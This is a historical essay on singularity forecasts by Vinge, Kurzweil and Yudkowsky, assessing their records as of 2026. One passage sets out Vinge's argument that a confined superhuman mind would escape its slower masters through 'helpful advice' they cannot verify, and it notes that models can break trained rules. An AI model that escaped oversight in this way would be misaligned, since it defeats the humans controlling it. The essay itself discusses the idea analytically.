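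Few forecasters of the period offered any such test. A halt in hardware progress would have counted heavily against his forecast, but continued progress does not show that anyone can write the software. From around 2005, close to the date he named, manufacturers could no longer make single processors much faster each year because the chips overheated. They put many processors side by side instead, and computing power per dollar kept rising. Neural networks happen to run very well on such chips.

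### Why he thought nobody could stop it

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He argued that each advance in automation is so useful in business, war and even art that a government that bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

Competition would make a country reluctant to stop alone, but it does not rule out countries stopping together. The nuclear powers that stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963 could detect one another's explosions. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. Whether Vinge was right therefore depends a good deal on whether governments can find out what their rivals are building, which he did not discuss.

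Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines confined and examining their results before using them. Vinge argued that such machines would escape. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner had a year to think for every 32 seconds that passed outside. He was sure that within a few years of the prisoner's time, anyone could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

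The prisoner escapes because the masters follow advice they can't fully check. They would be safer if they accepted only answers they could verify without trusting the source, such as a mathematical proof written so that a simple program can check each line. But most of what people want from a superhuman adviser, such as a plan for the economy, can't be checked that way.

Vinge called a fast but otherwise human mind "weakly superhuman", and thought that a strongly superhuman one would be worse to deal with. He suggested that running a dog's mind for a thousand years would not produce any human insight, so extra speed alone gives a poor idea of what a better kind of mind could do.

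Vinge also rejected building rules into the machine, like Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. This is only partly true of the systems companies now sell. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests made it more useful to most customers, which is one reason ChatGPT succeeded. But a model can still break the rules it was trained to follow. Vinge's objection concerns rules that would guarantee safety, and no company has been able to offer that guarantee.

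The only remaining protection was the goodwill of the superior beings themselves. Vinge recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He found the idea wonderful, but most of his friends did not believe in it, and he could not explain what a superior being would gain by following it.

### Two ways for humanity to end

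Vinge thought things could get "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, though he thought it might not be the most frightening. He pointed to the different ways in which people treat animals. In a world run by superhuman minds, minds of human ability might still be useful as components. Some of them might be human in most respects, but so devoted to one task that they would be considered mentally ill today.

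In the best case he could imagine, people would become their own successors. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might still appear to be in charge. Immortality would be possible, or at least a life as long as the universe could last.

Vinge doubted that anybody could really live for ever. A mind that stayed the same size would, after a few thousand years, seem "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". It would have to grow to avoid this, but Vinge asked what a mind that had grown enormously would have in common with the person who had wanted to live for ever.

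The first half of this dilemma is weaker than the second. A mind with a fixed memory has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself, but the number is vast. A memory of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ states, and a machine going through a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years to finish. Vinge's fear must therefore have been boredom, which would set in much sooner for some people than for others, and which a forgetful person might avoid altogether.

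The second half is harder to answer. Everyone changes between the ages of 5 and 60, and most people think they survive it. Parfit had argued in *Reasons and Persons* that survival is a matter of degree. People share most of their memories and character with who they were a year earlier, but over a very long life they may come to share almost nothing with who they were at the start. On that view, a mind that grows without limit outlives its original self, much as a family outlives its founder.

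If everyone took this path, eventually no human beings would be left, even though nobody had died. Many transhumanists would call that success. Vinge remarked that his best case matched people's happiest dreams from one angle but looked much like his worst case from another.

### The forecast in December 2026

In March 2023, thirty years after the symposium, OpenAI released GPT-4. It could pass many professional examinations but could not do the work of a good research scientist, so Vinge's shorter forecast failed.

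Several of the signs Vinge listed have appeared. Hardware reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power well before the software caught up, and critics of machine intelligence had good press for decades. Automation has reached highly skilled work such as programming, and illustrators and film-makers now compete with programs that can produce a spectacular image in seconds. It is less clear whether what he called true technological unemployment has appeared, because machines can take over many of a worker's tasks without taking over the whole job.

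The evidence from mathematics is stronger than any of these. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. In October, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an internal model at Anthropic had found, with no human input, the core of a surprisingly fast method for a famous logic problem. The method refuted an assumption on which computer scientists had built many other results. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

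Mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. The runaway progress Vinge described depends more on AI research, where a good idea may take weeks of experiments to test. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's own agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

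Machines have therefore joined the research community that Solomonoff's equations describe, and their share of the work is growing quickly. But a task of a few hours is a small part of a project. An agent with a 46 per cent chance at each such task would complete a project of five in a row unaided about 2 per cent of the time. In practice people check the work and agents try again, so agents are much more useful than this suggests. People still choose most of the research questions.

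For Vinge's prediction to come true by the end of 2030, machines would have to carry out research projects lasting months, decide which projects are worth doing, and succeed in fields where no program can check the answer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is only a target, but two more years of progress like 2026's would make it believable. An intelligence greater than any human's by 2030 is a serious possibility.

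Vinge's other claim, that the human era would end shortly afterwards, also requires each generation of machines to produce the next one faster than the last, although new chip factories and power stations take years to build. A doubling in seven months of the share of short tasks that agents can complete is consistent with either the start of such a process or ordinary rapid progress. The share can double only once more before it nears 100 per cent.

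## 1990 to 1999: Kurzweil's predictions and their record

Vinge dated a single event. Ray Kurzweil published hundreds of dated predictions, and enough of the dates have passed to test his method.

Kurzweil was already a successful inventor, best known for a machine that read printed books aloud to blind people, and took up forecasting for business reasons. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he recalled noticing that most inventions fail because they are launched before the necessary parts exist or after the opportunity has gone. From about 1980 he collected figures on the speed and price of technology so he could design products for the world that would exist when he finished them.

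In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½.

Chess suited the method unusually well because players and programs have ratings on the same scale. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil put the programs' progress at 45 points a year, so a program 350 points behind the champion would catch up in about eight years. Kasparov had played the best programs of 1990, found them feeble and was confident that none would ever come close to beating him. But the method depended on a good trend. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted a computer champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early.

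Admirers also credit the 1990 book with foreseeing the internet, because Kurzweil wrote that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, objected in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers. The French terminals make the forecast less original, but it was still correct, and many people in the computer business then doubted that Americans would ever want such a service.

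### The law of accelerating returns

The 1999 book rests on what Kurzweil called the law of accelerating returns:

1. Evolution keeps a record of what has worked, first in DNA and later in writing and computer files, so each advance can build on earlier ones.
2. Some advances improve the means of making further advances. Engineers use computers to design better computers, for example.
3. The time between important advances therefore gets shorter.
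4. Computing is the clearest case, so computing power per dollar will go on growing exponentially, even when a particular kind of hardware reaches its limits.

Kurzweil derived this from a more general "law of time and chaos", which was supposed to cover the early universe and the growth of a child as well. He wrote that the time between important events grows as disorder increases and shrinks as order increases. He defined order as information that fits a purpose. Nobody knows how to measure that across galaxies, embryos and computers, so the general law is closer to a metaphor than to a law of physics.

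His evidence for the third step was a list of events: the first cells 3.4 billion years ago, many-celled animals 700 million years ago, *Homo sapiens* perhaps 500,000 years ago, and the World Wide Web within the past few years. Such a list shows acceleration partly because people know recent history in more detail. An author who includes the sewing machine and the bicycle but gives a billion years of bacterial chemistry a single line will find acceleration whatever the actual pace of change.

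The second step describes a real effect, but it doesn't determine how fast progress will be. Better tools make each improvement easier, but improvements also get harder to find, as Bloom and his colleagues showed for computer chips.

The fourth step has much better evidence. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from 1900 to 1998 by the number of calculations a second that $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical parts, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He used a scale where each step up means ten times more, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The machines lay close to a straight line, with a slight upward bend because computing power per dollar had doubled every three years at the start of the century and every year by the end. It took about ninety years to reach a million calculations a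 second for $1,000, and by 1998 engineers were adding another million every day.

Kurzweil's most useful point was that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of the five technologies. He chose the machines himself, and the first, dated 1900, is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished. But the curve rises so far that a tenfold mistake about one machine hardly changes its slope. A more serious problem is that the economist William Nordhaus, who assembled his own figures in 2007, found a sharp break around the Second World War, with much slower progress before it. The break seems to reflect the arrival of electronics rather than a single law operating for a century.

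Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by about 2020 and another technology to take over "without missing a beat". He suggested stacked chips, computing with light or DNA, and carbon nanotube circuits. He knew the objection that exponential growth usually stops. Rabbits introduced to Australia multiply until they run out of room, and prosperity had slowed human population growth. He answered that computing draws on two unlimited resources, its own increasing order and the disorder around it. By 2010 he had accepted that physics sets limits, which he calculated people would reach late in this century.

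Von Foerster and his colleagues had defended their doomsday equation in much the same way, by pointing out that technology had always kept up before. Four replacements in a century are decent evidence that engineers will find a fifth, but they are little help in predicting when, and a delay of a few years is enough to make a dated forecast wrong.

### Twenty years away

To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. He multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each, and supposed that every connection performs 200 calculations a second:

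10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

This is 200 times Moravec's highest estimate. The number of cells is about right, but by using the figure of 200, Kurzweil treated every connection as busy all the time, and most nerve cells fire far less often. At an average of one signal a second, the same multiplication gives 10¹⁴, Moravec's figure. However, a connection may do the equivalent of more than one calculation when a signal arrives. Kurzweil said that his number was on the high side and that other estimates were 10 to 1,000 times lower.

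In Kurzweil's forecasts, as in Moravec's, a mistake about the brain's speed has little effect on the date when computers are predicted to match it. *'Human' machines*, an admiring 1999 review in the Christian Science Monitor, gave that speed as 20 billion calculations a second, which is a million times too low. If computing speed doubled every year, even an error that large would shift the date by only 20 years.

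The assumed rate of growth matters much more. Kurzweil wrote that $2,000 of specialised chips could simulate 2 billion neural connections a second in 1997. Doubling that figure every year for 23 years gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ a second in 2020. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and ordinary personal computers, which are less suited to the work, to take until 2025.

Kurzweil (1992) had already made this calculation in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for librarians. He used the same figure for the brain and concluded that a personal neural computer would match it in 2012. He assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, so that total power would double every nine. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2020, so the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 21. He now allowed 12 months for each doubling,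 and over 27 doublings the three extra months add almost seven years.

Kurzweil thought that fast hardware would also need the right software to be intelligent, and he proposed two sources for it. Researchers could scan the brain and copy its circuits, or train large neural networks that would learn to read and then work through the world's books. Companies in the 2020s used the second method, with very little help from brain scans.

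### From 2009 to 2099

The later chapters describe four years as though Kurzweil were living in them. These are the forecasts that bear most on machines and mortality.

| Year | Computing power | Machines and people | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A trillion calculations a second for $1,000 | Telephones translate speech; most routine business involves a simulated person | New treatments have reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease |
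| 2019 | One human brain for $4,000 | People begin to have relationships with automated companions | Life expectancy is over 100 |
| 2029 | A thousand human brains for $1,000 | Machines claim to be conscious, and most people believe them | Life expectancy is about 120 |
| 2099 | A billion times all human brains together for one cent | No clear distinction between people and computers | "Life expectancy" no longer means anything for intelligent beings |

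(The book's table of contents gives the price of a brain in 2019 as $1,000.)

Kurzweil gave some attention to catastrophe. In a dialogue set in 2019, a character named Molly recalls that a former student in Oklahoma released an engineered influenza virus in 2013 and killed 16,000 people. She compares the situation to ten billion people standing knee-deep in flammable liquid, waiting for somebody to light a match. Elsewhere Kurzweil wrote that our ancestors had outlived the other kinds of human, probably because they had better technology, and that this was not a good sign for people once machines overtook them.

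He did not take that thought very far. In his account of 2029, machines cause no alarm because their designers made them obedient, and people can no longer manage without them. By 2099 most people have become machines themselves, so the question of who wins no longer arises. Bill Joy, a leading computer scientist who met Kurzweil in 1998, found this future much more frightening than Kurzweil did.

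### Survival by backup

Kurzweil expected people to move into computers gradually. They would start with implants to replace failing memory, and well before 2100 they would copy their whole minds, connection by connection. The copying would require understanding what each small part of the brain does, but not how the whole brain thinks.

He then argued, as Moravec had, that people die with their bodies because their minds cannot move to other hardware. Someone who had become software could move to a new machine or, if the machine broke without warning, restart from the last saved copy. Immortality would then depend on making backups often enough.

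Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year. A person with one copy would last 100 years on average. A person with three, who replaces any lost copy at the end of each year, would last a million years on average if the losses were independent. But a war, a hostile program or the collapse of the electricity supply might destroy every copy at once. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 a year, the average falls to about 1,000 years, and adding more copies would barely raise it. Backups therefore protect people very well from private accidents, but not from disasters that could kill everybody. Frozen bodies are exposed to the same disasters, because someone has to keep delivering liquid nitrogen.

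Kurzweil recognised that copying a mind, like Cooper's and Moravec's schemes, raises the question of whether the copy is the original person. He thought there were strong arguments on both sides, and predicted only that the copies would believe they had survived and that other people would come to agree.

The question is particularly awkward for backups. If a copy isn't the original person while that person is alive, it is hard to see how the person's death could make it so. People who hold that a person is a pattern can reply that the original and the copy are the same person, but then that person loses something when either one dies.

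### The date 2045

In his 1999 chapter on the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil used "singularity" as physicists do, for the single point from which the universe expanded. Over the next few years he adopted Vinge's sense of the word, and he used it in the title of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he first set the date of the singularity at 2045.

Because his curve was exponential, Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, which was his estimate for all the human brains on Earth, at 10¹⁶ for each of 10 billion people. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machines built in a single year would have a billion times that capacity. He judged this change profound enough to call it the singularity.

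The figure of a billion does not follow from the mathematics. At one doubling a year, a forecaster who thought a thousand times was enough would choose a date about 20 years earlier.

### Who marks the answers?

Expert predictions are usually poor, particularly when experts don't learn quickly whether they were right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) therefore used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies, along with older claims such as those from the Dartmouth meeting. Several people have graded the book's predictions, with very different results.

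| Judge | Predictions | Right or nearly right | Mixed or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

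In his fuller review, Kurzweil counted 115 of the 147 predictions as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He used "essentially correct" for predictions that would come true within a few years. He complained that critics picked out a handful of failures and ignored the rest. One critic had listed only eight predictions and called five false.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, tried to avoid this kind of selection. He first marked ten predictions, chosen at random, and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) then reported how outside volunteers rated the predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. Each of the first nine volunteers received the 172 statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early would not all judge the same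 ones. A second group, recruited by a charity volunteering site, judged the predictions more harshly.

He repeated the exercise in 2020 for the chapter on 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that the volunteers marked 52 per cent of the statements plainly false and another 15 per cent weakly false. They were unanimous about five statements, all of which they marked false. One predicted three-dimensional telephone images so lifelike that people could not tell whether a visitor was really in the room.

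The totals depend a good deal on how the judge divides the text. Kurzweil first counted 108 predictions in the 2009 chapter and later 147, while Armstrong counted 172. One of Armstrong's volunteers cited a passage in which Kurzweil says that intelligent roads are in use for long journeys but that local roads are still mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast scored 50 per cent even though it was wrong about roads.

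Lateness also matters in judging the predictions. Kurzweil argued that if a computer passes for human in 2033 instead of 2029, he will have lost his bet on the subject but his picture of the future will still be essentially correct. This is reasonable when the critics expected the event to take centuries, but less so for ten-year forecasts, where almost everyone expects smaller and faster computers and only the timing is hard to predict. Rennie noted that Kurzweil himself blamed bad timing for the failure of most inventions.

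None of these percentages measures skill directly, because a forecaster can raise a score by adding safe predictions. Of the predictions for 2019, the volunteers most confidently rated as true the one that poverty would still be a political issue. Many of the bolder predictions also depend on one another, so a forecaster who is wrong about virtual reality will also be wrong about virtual meetings, virtual medicine and virtual sex.

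Even so, the outside verdicts are more believable than Kurzweil's own, because some of his predictions were wrong on any reading. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of Forbes found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong, including continued economic expansion in a year when the world was in its worst recession since the 1930s. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* made the most useful observation, that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology. Few people in 1999 would have expected neural networks to succeed or telephones to understand ordinary speech.

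### Three-dimensional chips

One of the disputed predictions was that three-dimensional chips, which have stacked layers of circuits, would be in common use by 2009.

Kurzweil marked this prediction correct. Manufacturers were stacking circuits in most image sensors, the chips that record pictures in digital cameras, and Samsung announced stacked memory in December 2010. He admitted that most other kinds of chip were still flat, but he had not predicted that all chips would be stacked.

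Rennie judged the prediction wrong in IEEE Spectrum. He called stacked chips a niche product and cited a 2008 market survey's forecast that even in 2015 they would make up about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest of the chip market. Kurzweil also quoted a forecast of 6 per cent by 2015, but as evidence that the technology was on its way.

Kurzweil and Rennie largely agreed about the facts but read "common" differently. Kurzweil took it to mean that an ordinary person might own a three-dimensional chip, and Rennie took it to mean that a typical chip would be three-dimensional. In the book, Kurzweil argued that building chips in three dimensions would keep computers improving once transistors stopped shrinking. Stacked image sensors in cameras don't serve that purpose, so the prediction was wrong for 2009 in the sense that mattered to his argument. Samsung began mass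 production of stacked flash memory in 2013, and within about five years most flash memory was stacked, so the prediction was right about the direction but most of a decade early.

### Computing per dollar

The hardware forecasts should be easier to judge because they give figures, but a computer's speed depends on how precisely it handles each number. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is often enough to run a neural network, and a chip can process many more 4-bit numbers than 32-bit numbers per second.

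Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 came true. In 2008 a graphics card costing about $300 could already perform more than a trillion 32-bit operations a second. Supercomputers were a little late. He had expected one to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second around 2010, but China's Tianhe-2 was the first to exceed that comfortably on the standard test, in 2013. That test uses 64-bit numbers, so this is the strictest of these comparisons.

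The forecast for 2019 failed badly. By then, $4,000 in 1999 dollars was equivalent to about $6,000. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares the predicted machine with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and whose graphics chip could perform 11 trillion 32-bit operations a second, about 1,800 times too slow. A buyer who spent $6,000 mainly on graphics cards could have got roughly five times that speed, which was still more than 300 times too slow.

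By January 2025, NVIDIA was selling a graphics card, the RTX 5090, for $1,999, or about $1,050 in 1999 money. These are its maximum speeds, according to the manufacturer:

| Precision | Trillion operations a second | Shortfall from 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 105 | 190 times |
| 16-bit | 419 | 48 times |
| 8-bit | 838 | 24 times |
| 4-bit | 1,676 | 12 times |

Even this favors Kurzweil, because simulating one connection takes a multiplication and an addition, which manufacturers count as two operations, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer. So $1,000 did not buy the computing power of a brain in 2020 or 2025, unless a brain has much less of it than he assumed.

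The shortfall is due to the rate of growth. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 256 in 20 years, compared with about a million if it doubled every year. It would still fall short at the end of 2026 by a factor of about 110 at 32 bits and 7 at 4 bits.

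Moravec, who assumed that computing power would double every two years, did better. The power he forecast for a $1,000 machine in 2030 arrived more than a decade early, measured in 32-bit operations. He later raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion operations per second and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s. The RTX 5090 barely reaches that figure.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 can now be met only if progress speeds up sharply. Computing power per dollar would have to double about every seven months to get from the card's 4-bit speed to 10²⁶ in 20 years.

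### Passing for human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to test machine intelligence by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

Kurzweil predicted that computers would still fail the Turing test in 2009. He expected that by 2019 there would be many reports of computers passing, but that experts would reject them because the judges were too naive or the interviews too short. He expected computers to pass valid versions by 2029. The 2019 prediction came true early. In 2014, organisers from the University of Reading announced that a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed by fooling a third of its judges. Few researchers took the claim seriously.

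Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better experiment in 2025. Each judge spent five minutes talking to a person and a program at the same time, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who spent a lot of time online, judges chose it over the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

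Judges who could not tell the difference would pick the machine as the human half the time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of cases because they were looking for the wrong signs of a machine, such as a lack of slang or personality, which a machine can learn to avoid. Still, the program easily passed the test that Turing described, about 25 years after he expected it and four years before Kurzweil's date.

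In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, staked $20,000 between them on whether a computer would pass a harder version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. The winner chooses a charity to receive the money. Under their rules, three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the people. A machine indistinguishable from a person could still fail the ranking by chance.

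Kapor argued that people learn what it is like to be human by having bodies, feelings and other people around them, and that a machine could not learn this from reading. His now looks like the weaker side of the bet, because people have written a great deal about having bodies and feelings, and programs that learned from that writing can discuss both convincingly.

The 2025 experiment doesn't settle the wager, because in two hours a determined judge could return to earlier answers to look for contradictions, or set puzzles that catch out programs but not people. The best models of 2026 would also need to show less knowledge and type more slowly, and their makers generally train them to say that they are machines. But these are mostly matters of training, and three years remain. If somebody builds a program for the test and the two men arrange it properly, Kurzweil will probably win.

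Kurzweil's date for this would then have been very accurate, although he was wrong about the price of hardware. He had tied human-level machines to the point when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing. Long before that was possible, a few companies spent billions of dollars on computers and found that neural networks could hold a conversation. His figure for the brain's computing power may also have been too high.

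### Life expectancy in 2019

Kurzweil's forecast that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019 was one of his worst. American life expectancy was 78.8 years in 2019. It had risen by about 2 years since 1999, but the forecast required a rise of more than 23. Life expectancy was about 73 worldwide, and even in Japan it was only about 84.

A sudden rise of that size was never likely. In middle and old age, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Halving the risk at every age therefore gives everyone the death rate of somebody eight years younger, and adds roughly eight years to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 79 to above 100 would take between two and three halvings, or preventing about 85 per cent of deaths at every age. Curing cancer alone would add only a few years, because most of the people saved would soon die of something else.

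Kurzweil compared his figure with the rise in life expectancy since the Industrial Revolution, when it was under 40 years, so he seems to have meant ordinary life expectancy. He could say that he meant how long babies born in 2019 will eventually live, but nobody can check that until the next century.

In 2010 he explained his optimism more fully, arguing that medicine had advanced slowly because it relied on accidental discoveries, and that it would advance exponentially now that biologists could read and edit genes as information. The cost of reading a human genome did fall, from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in 2019. Treatments did not advance as quickly, because researchers still have to give drugs to patients and wait for the results. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine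 years since 1950.

American life expectancy was 79.0 years in 2024 and would have to rise by 41 years to reach Kurzweil's figure of 120 by 2029.

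## 1996 to 2003: the singularity disputed and existential risk defined

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, published a web page, "Staring into the Singularity", arguing that computing power would become infinite. Unlike Kurzweil, he therefore did not have to pick a level of computing power and argue that reaching it would matter. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the page on the Extropians' e-mail list, along with an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

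### Two years, one year, six months

Computers double in speed every two years, Yudkowsky reasoned, because human engineers need about two years to design faster ones. Suppose that the engineers are one day programs running on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

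2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Computing power therefore becomes infinite after four years. This is hyperbolic growth, as in the doomsday equation, but it comes from faster engineers rather than more people.

An early version of the essay gave about 2035 as the date when computers would match people. Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) gave an earlier date in *Nanotechnology*, a message to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and existing computers at 10¹², a gap of about 17 doublings. At 18 months each, these would take 25 years. The accelerating series would then add another three years, putting the singularity in about 2025. In the same message, he called the essay's arguments "totally implausible", partly because bacteria in a dish also multiply but do not outweigh the world in four days.

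In October 1997 Yudkowsky preferred 2008 as the date of the singularity. He reckoned that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, a year earlier for each year that passed. At that rate, the expected date and the current date would coincide in about 2008. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that in his experience the singularity stayed 20 to 30 years away.

In January 2001 Yudkowsky still favoured 2008, with a range up to 2020, and thought 2025 ridiculously late. He had concluded that the brain, whose nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, uses vast numbers of them in parallel to do what a fast chip can do in sequence, and that a program would need a thousand to ten thousand times less computing power than he had assumed. By then he also believed he could write the program himself. The essay gave the date as 2021 when Papworth (2005) quoted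 it in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. All these dates except 2035 have passed.

The series does sum to four years, but only if every part of the work speeds up. That would not be the case if six months of the original two years went into building factories and making chips, and faster thinking did not shorten that time.

| Doublings | Years taken if all the work speeds up | Years taken if six months never does |
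|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 8.0 |
| 14 | 3.9998 | 10.0 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | Never |

A single fixed delay removes the infinity, because the doubling time then levels off near six months and growth becomes exponential. After ten years the computers are still about 16,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times if human engineers had kept doubling computer speed every two years. The argument therefore doesn't prove that progress would become infinite, but it does give a reason to expect a sharp acceleration if machines can do the engineers' work.

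### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, had objected within days of hearing the argument. Hanson (1996) pointed out that computing power is not the same as intelligence. Two years later he organised a debate on Vinge's version of the singularity, because he found that conversations on the subject wandered too much to examine any one claim properly. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people and 13 sent comments. I. J. Good, Drexler and Moravec were invited but did not send comments. Vinge answered the comments, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list for two weeks in September 1998.

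Hanson's main objection was diminishing returns. A machine that makes itself 1 per cent smarter can make the next 1 per cent improvement sooner only if that improvement is no harder to find. People usually make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most useful ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for most of the century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers far more capable, but chips had kept improving at the same rate because the designs had become harder.

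He then tested the argument against the historical record. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computers had not improved three times as quickly as a result. He also did not expect doubling the number of people in chip research to halve the time to the next doubling. He asked the others in the exchange of posts whether anyone had figures on this (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

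Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that the number of chip researchers had risen eighteenfold. The rise was spread over about 22 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more work than the last. If a researcher who thinks twice as fast is worth two, each step in Yudkowsky's series would take 57 per cent as long as the one before, instead of 50 per cent, and the series would add up to about 4.7 years instead of 4. Hanson was right that the work gets harder. But on this evidence, it would have to get harder several times as quickly to prevent an explosion, and delays in building and testing are the more serious obstacle.

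Yudkowsky conceded to the list that his series illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation, since nobody could justify extending the same doubling time forever. But he also said that, with a brain's worth of computing power and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could build a machine of greater than human ability within five years. He expected the singularity between an hour and a year later. He offered no evidence for this except his confidence in his own ideas.

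Max More, co-founder of Extropy magazine, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligent machine would still have to operate in the ordinary economy. It would need money, suppliers and the cooperation of slow-moving organisations, and it would have to wait for the results of experiments. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became visible.

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned whether one inventor could get decisively ahead. To dominate everyone else, the owner of a new technology would have to be able and willing to detect and stop every rival, including people who hid. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not manage to dominate the others. Large projects also need specialists in so many fields that a small group would soon have to hire outsiders. Damien Sullivan, another member of the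 list, suggested that companies were already superhuman intelligences, since no single person understands all of a Boeing 747.

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) allows for explosive growth in a model with two modes. People's preference for spending now limits investment in the slow mode, while only the world's wealth limits it in the fast mode. Past trends suggested that the economy might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half, and a new technology could bring the switch forward only by greatly raising the return on investment. Machines that replace skilled workers might do that, so the model does not exclude Vinge's date.

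### Can people predict a superior mind?

Several of the commentators objected less to the idea of superhuman machines than to Vinge's claim that nobody could know what would follow them. People often compared humans facing such machines to insects facing humans. Finney replied that insects predict people quite well in the ways that matter to insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around humans without understanding them. Someone playing Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but could predict with some confidence that it would win.

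Hanson thought the comparison with animals misleading for another reason. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, because they cannot handle abstract ideas at all. People, however, can reason abstractly and already have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds cleverer than their own. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that a superior mind would still be subject to the speed of light and to mathematical limits on what any computer can calculate.

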